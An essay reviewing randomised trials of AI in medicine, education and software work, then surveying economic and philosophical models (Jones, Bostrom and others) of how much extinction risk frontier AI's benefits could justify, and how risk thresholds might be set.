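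Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, so a better measure than the number found is how many women develop a cancer between screenings. Those are often cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI method was no worse, and it took much less of the radiologists' time.

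General models have a weaker record with patients. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion. The 2025 biology trial found a similar gap between the information models can provide and what novices achieve with them. All three models in Bean's study date from 2024. Newer ones might ask better questions, but it would take a trial to show that.

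Trained staff seem to benefit more from these models. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits in 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o checked some clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the assistant. Their patients were not clearly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. The study is good evidence that the assistant improved care, but it does not yet show that patients' health improved, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

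The main use in American hospitals is more routine, with AI "scribes" that listen to appointments and draft the doctor's notes. A randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that one product cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with doctors who had no scribe, while another made no clear difference.

### Education

Trials in education have produced both the most encouraging results and one of the clearest warnings. In a 2025 study, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students learned one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But they were tested immediately afterwards, so the study didn't measure how much they retained, and the results may not hold for students outside Harvard.

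A World Bank study in Nigeria, also from 2025, is more relevant to most of the world's schools. Over six weeks, secondary school students attended after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and a teacher to guide them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students randomly assigned to no extra sessions, enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Because the comparison group got no extra lessons, some of the gain must come from the lessons themselves, and the study can't separate that part from the effect of Copilot.

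A study in Turkey suggests that chatbots can harm learning. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary school students access to GPT-4 during maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had never had it. They had apparently been copying answers. A second version gave hints prepared by teachers without giving away the solution. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had no chatbot.

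The same model therefore did harm in only one of the two designs, but it didn't help students in either once they had to work alone. A school system that measured only the practice scores would have reported a great success.

### Work

Software developers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, and it now has a very large effect on their activity. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so this figure measures how many changes developers submit, not the quality of those changes.

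Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined whether the increase in coding with AI led to more finished software and more use of it. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and there was no corresponding rise in downloads.

Developers' own impressions are a bad substitute for such measurements. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably speed such developers up, but it has trouble measuring by how much, partly because many of them now refuse to do the tasks without AI.

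The effects are smaller outside software. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared a survey of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time and had no detectable effect on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before most workplaces had agents. In August 2026, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

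### Why large gains on tasks become small gains in output

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If AI makes one part of a job k times as fast, and that part used to take up a share s of the total time, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

The table takes a k of 2.8, which is what a 180% increase in coding would amount to if it came entirely from speed.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that part is 2.8 times as fast | Whole job, if that part takes no time at all |
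|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 times | 1.25 times |
| 36% | 1.3 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 1.47 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.06 times | 5 times |

Demirer and colleagues found 180% more coding but only 30% more releases, which is what we'd expect if coding were 36% of the work. I chose that share to fit their result, so it proves nothing, but it's believable because people also have to decide what the software should do, review and test the changes, and support the users. At that share, even a model that wrote all the code instantly would raise releases by only 56%.

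The same arithmetic applies to drug development. Anthropic says Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to document a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). Even if the vendor's claim is right, saving ten weeks would cut less than 2% from the 10 to 15 years a drug usually takes to develop. Most of the remaining time goes to work that faster writing doesn't speed up, such as waiting to see how patients respond.

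Earnings are an even less direct measure of the benefits, because when every competitor has the same tool, customers may get most of the gain through lower prices or better service. McKinsey's 37% also counts firms that report any effect at all, so it would stay flat even if the firms that already benefited came to benefit much more. The flat share is good evidence that gains aren't yet spreading to new firms, but weaker evidence about their total size.

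### Benefits that don't need the newest models

Few of the benefits measured so far in medicine and education came from a model that was at the frontier at the time. The Swedish screening software and the tools behind rentosertib are narrow systems. So is AlphaFold, which has given biologists free structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The Nigerian lessons used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the Turkish study suggests that a better-designed lesson mattered more than a better model would have.

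However, this evidence is biased towards old models. A good trial takes a year or more to run and publish, so there are hardly any results for the models of 2026. The trials show that older and narrower systems can do a lot of good, but they don't rule out that newer ones would do more.

The price of a given level of AI ability also falls quickly. Stanford's AI Index calculated that using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices for a fixed level of performance were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. A school that can't afford today's best model may be able to afford an equally capable one in a year or two.

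Open-weight models also follow closely. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and Casper puts the gap at about six months. An average over many benchmarks can hide a longer gap in some skills, especially on long and difficult tasks. A delay of a few months hardly matters for most classrooms and clinics, though. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself can also keep its patients' records on site.

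Even research mathematics doesn't always need an unreleased model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's claim that mathematicians using its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window wrote six papers that solve five open problems. It is hard to judge from outside how much of the mathematics came from the model and how much from the people working with it.

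### Benefits that do

First Proof, a test in February 2026, gives a more direct comparison. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published, so no model could have memorised them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the best public models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran a model it was still training, and judged from experts' feedback that at least five of its proofs were probably correct.

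The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff worked alongside the model, and the company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the attempt as a week's side project with flaws in its method. Still, the newer model seems to have solved at least twice as many problems as anything the public could use.

Later that year an internal version of Astra solved ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used other mathematicians' recent ideas without properly citing them. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that older models later reproduced one of the ten results. This slightly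 weakens the case for the newest model, though a problem is easier once somebody has shown it can be solved.

Frontier models matter for problems like these because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through a proof has usually proved nothing, whereas a chatbot slightly worse than the best can still explain fractions well. Drug design and engineering may also contain many problems of this kind, as developers hope, but the evidence for that still comes mostly from mathematics.

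Cheap models also depend partly on expensive ones. Distillation needs a large model to copy from, and developers learn from frontier projects which methods work, so benefits that don't require today's frontier models often depended on earlier ones. If frontier development stopped, people could keep spreading and improving the use of existing models for years, but the supply of new abilities to copy would shrink.

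### The same lag for useful and dangerous abilities

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which usually helps schools and small companies but also makes it harder to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers by restricting access. Falling prices have the same two effects.

Attackers may even gain sooner, since they don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. If equally capable models will be cheap within a year, that short lag weakens the popular arguments that only the newest models bring benefits and that restricting them contains their dangers for long.

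Discoveries are a partial exception, because a proof or a drug candidate has to be found only once, while a tutor or a medical assistant helps only the people who can use it. A developer could keep its strongest model private, use it to look for discoveries like these and publish the results. That would give everyone much of the scientific benefit without giving attackers the model. OpenAI did roughly this in October, although this approach leaves the developer to choose the problems.

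## How much risk could the benefits justify?

Even if people agreed on all the facts about frontier AI, they would still have to decide how much risk its benefits justify. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate this. Their answers range from almost none to 97%, largely because they count different things as benefits and losses.

The simplest rule compares averages. Let U₀ be the value of the future without the technology, U₁ its value with the technology if all goes well, and p the chance of losing everything. The gamble is worth (1 − p) × U₁ on average, so the rule accepts it if:

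p ≤ 1 − U₀/U₁

If the technology doubles the value of the future, the rule allows a risk of up to 50%. If it raises that value by a tenth, the limit is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If it multiplies it by 1,000, the limit is 99.9%.

Few people would take that last gamble, so the rule's assumptions matter. It gives the loss of everything a value of zero, and treats a safe outcome as no better than a gamble with the same average value. It assumes somebody knows p, and that the world must choose between having the technology now and never having it. It also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gets them.

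### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of extinction. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average yearly consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should continue. As they get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. They should stop when it reaches ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then offsets the gain.

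How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

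Jones calls his risk rates "completely made up". If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, people shouldn't start at all under either assumption, because they would lose 12% each year and gain 10%.

In his second model, people face a single risk at the moment they adopt the AI, so the acceptance rule applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

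| Value of each doubling of consumption | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies surprisingly little risk. In the middle row, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. If living standards would otherwise not improve, reaching 7 would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

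Longer lives change the result because, in the model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, and no trial of AI in medicine has shown a gain close to that size.

### Spending to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build the technology anyway. The paper starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid pandemic, in response to a disease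 with a death rate of about 0.3%.

In his main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years, or more than $13,000 per person per year. This would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

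Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Including as many future people as are alive today raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so the exact percentages mean little. But the case for spending at least 1% holds across a wide range of guesses, whereas the first model's conclusion about whether to use AI reversed when the yearly risk rose from 1% to 2%. Companies would bear only part of the harm and are unlikely to spend this much voluntarily, so Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

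### Future people and the cost of delay

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) considered a future in which people settle other stars. He calculated that each second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, which seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

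Bostrom concluded the opposite for anyone who gives all those possible lives equal weight. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

Speed matters more to someone who counts only people already alive, because they may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026) takes this narrower view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell told AP in December that building superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day.

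He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years, and the acceptance rule would allow a risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These figures show when a gamble would raise average life expectancy, which is a poor guide to whether anyone should take it. Hardly anyone would defend a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three very long lives, yet the average would be the same. Jones mentions a related problem with his own model, which treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, though many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

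### What waiting is worth

Waiting might keep most of the benefit while reducing the risk. Bostrom therefore also models a world in which safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m′ the chance with it, and r the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his basic version, people should wait until that risk has fallen to:

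(m − m′) ÷ (m + r)

He sets m at 2.5% and m′ at about 0.07%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 10.5% and the answer is 19%. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people should wait eight months before launching if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. Either way, they would launch with roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

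The 2.5% annual death rate is much too high for the near future. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With 0.76% in the formula, the risk has to fall to 6%, and people who start at a 20% risk should wait about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since death rates will rise as today's population ages, but the eight-month answer still depends heavily on a simplification.

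Other such models are also fragile. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to allow for a pause. He found an error in his code the following year, and the corrected results support a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

In his more detailed versions, Bostrom often recommends developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the actual system. He also warns that a pause might never end, or could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its own lead on a pause, because the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay in November resembles this, although it came before training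 instead of before release.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the general position of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he has less time left to live than the average person in Bostrom's model and, by its reasoning, more to gain from faster AI development. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculation to support faster development, even though it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better view.

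### Who takes the risk

Unlike patients considering surgery, the people whom superintelligence would put at risk have not been asked whether they accept that risk. Their interests also differ from one another's. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while those who are young, healthy and comfortable would do better to wait. In Jones's model, too, the rich should be less willing to take the risk, because extra consumption adds little to their lives. The executives who decide how fast to develop AI are mostly rich, so both arguments give them a personal reason for caution, though profit and fame may outweigh it.

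Self-interest can also lead people to take too much risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

The best reply to the objection about consent is that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die waiting for a cure. No policy could get everyone's permission, and governments already decide how much risk to allow on roads and in factories. The objection is therefore stronger against a company that decides alone than against an elected government that approves the risk. But even an elected government can't consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would also die in a catastrophe.

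### The numbers people use

In 2025, Amodei said he thought there was a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", AP reports. In a study published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers whose work had appeared in leading AI journals and conferences. According to Jones, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%.

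In the middle row of Jones's table, a 5% or 10% risk is more than faster growth alone would justify, but well below the 29% limit if AI also halves the death rate. Whether such a risk is justified therefore depends on the benefits assumed. Amodei's 25% isn't directly comparable with the table's limits, because a future can go very badly without everyone dying.

These numbers are also guesses. A weather forecaster who predicts a 25% chance of rain can check hundreds of such forecasts against what happened, but there are no past superintelligences to check these estimates against. Experts who share assumptions may be wrong in the same way, so a survey of thousands shows what the field believes but is only weak evidence of the true risk.

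Defenders of such estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number are still judging the risk. A company that builds a more powerful model has in effect decided that the danger is low enough. The defenders are right about this, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. It is a better reason to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates than to rely on any one of them.

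### Why aviation can set a limit

By aviation's standards, all these risks are enormous. According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, a passenger would have to fly nonstop for almost 6,000 years to face a 5% risk, and a crash would kill hundreds of people at most.

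The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because safety limits reflect what engineers can achieve as well as how much people value their lives. Manufacturers can meet the aviation limit and still sell affordable planes. Patients accept far greater risks in surgery when they have no safer treatment. But the comparison still shows how unusual it would be for a society to knowingly accept a 5% chance of losing everyone.

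Regulators can enforce the aviation limit because engineers can test parts, count failures and investigate crashes. At a 2025 meeting convened by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, some experts pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly and have few past accidents to learn from. Their many uses also make the possible harms hard to estimate. Other experts replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss limits for it, according to the OECD.

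*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can even list the disasters that frontier AI might cause, which may be a harder problem than the lack of data. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug might damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, and mainly has to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that make this possible.

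Carpenter and colleagues suggest a method that the US government already uses for terrorism insurance. In 2024, the government gave insurers a detailed description of an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta and asked what their losses would be. For AI, one group would write scenarios like this and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate their probability and cost, repeating the exercise as they learned more. The probabilities would still be guesses, but others could see and challenge the reasoning behind them.

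Developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid the problem by setting limits on what a model can do, which testers can measure. Such a limit is hard to translate into a probability of harm. Deciding what probability is acceptable also requires a value judgement, and some of the OECD's experts warned that a precise number can hide this. They wanted the public involved in setting the limits, along with governments, researchers and the companies.
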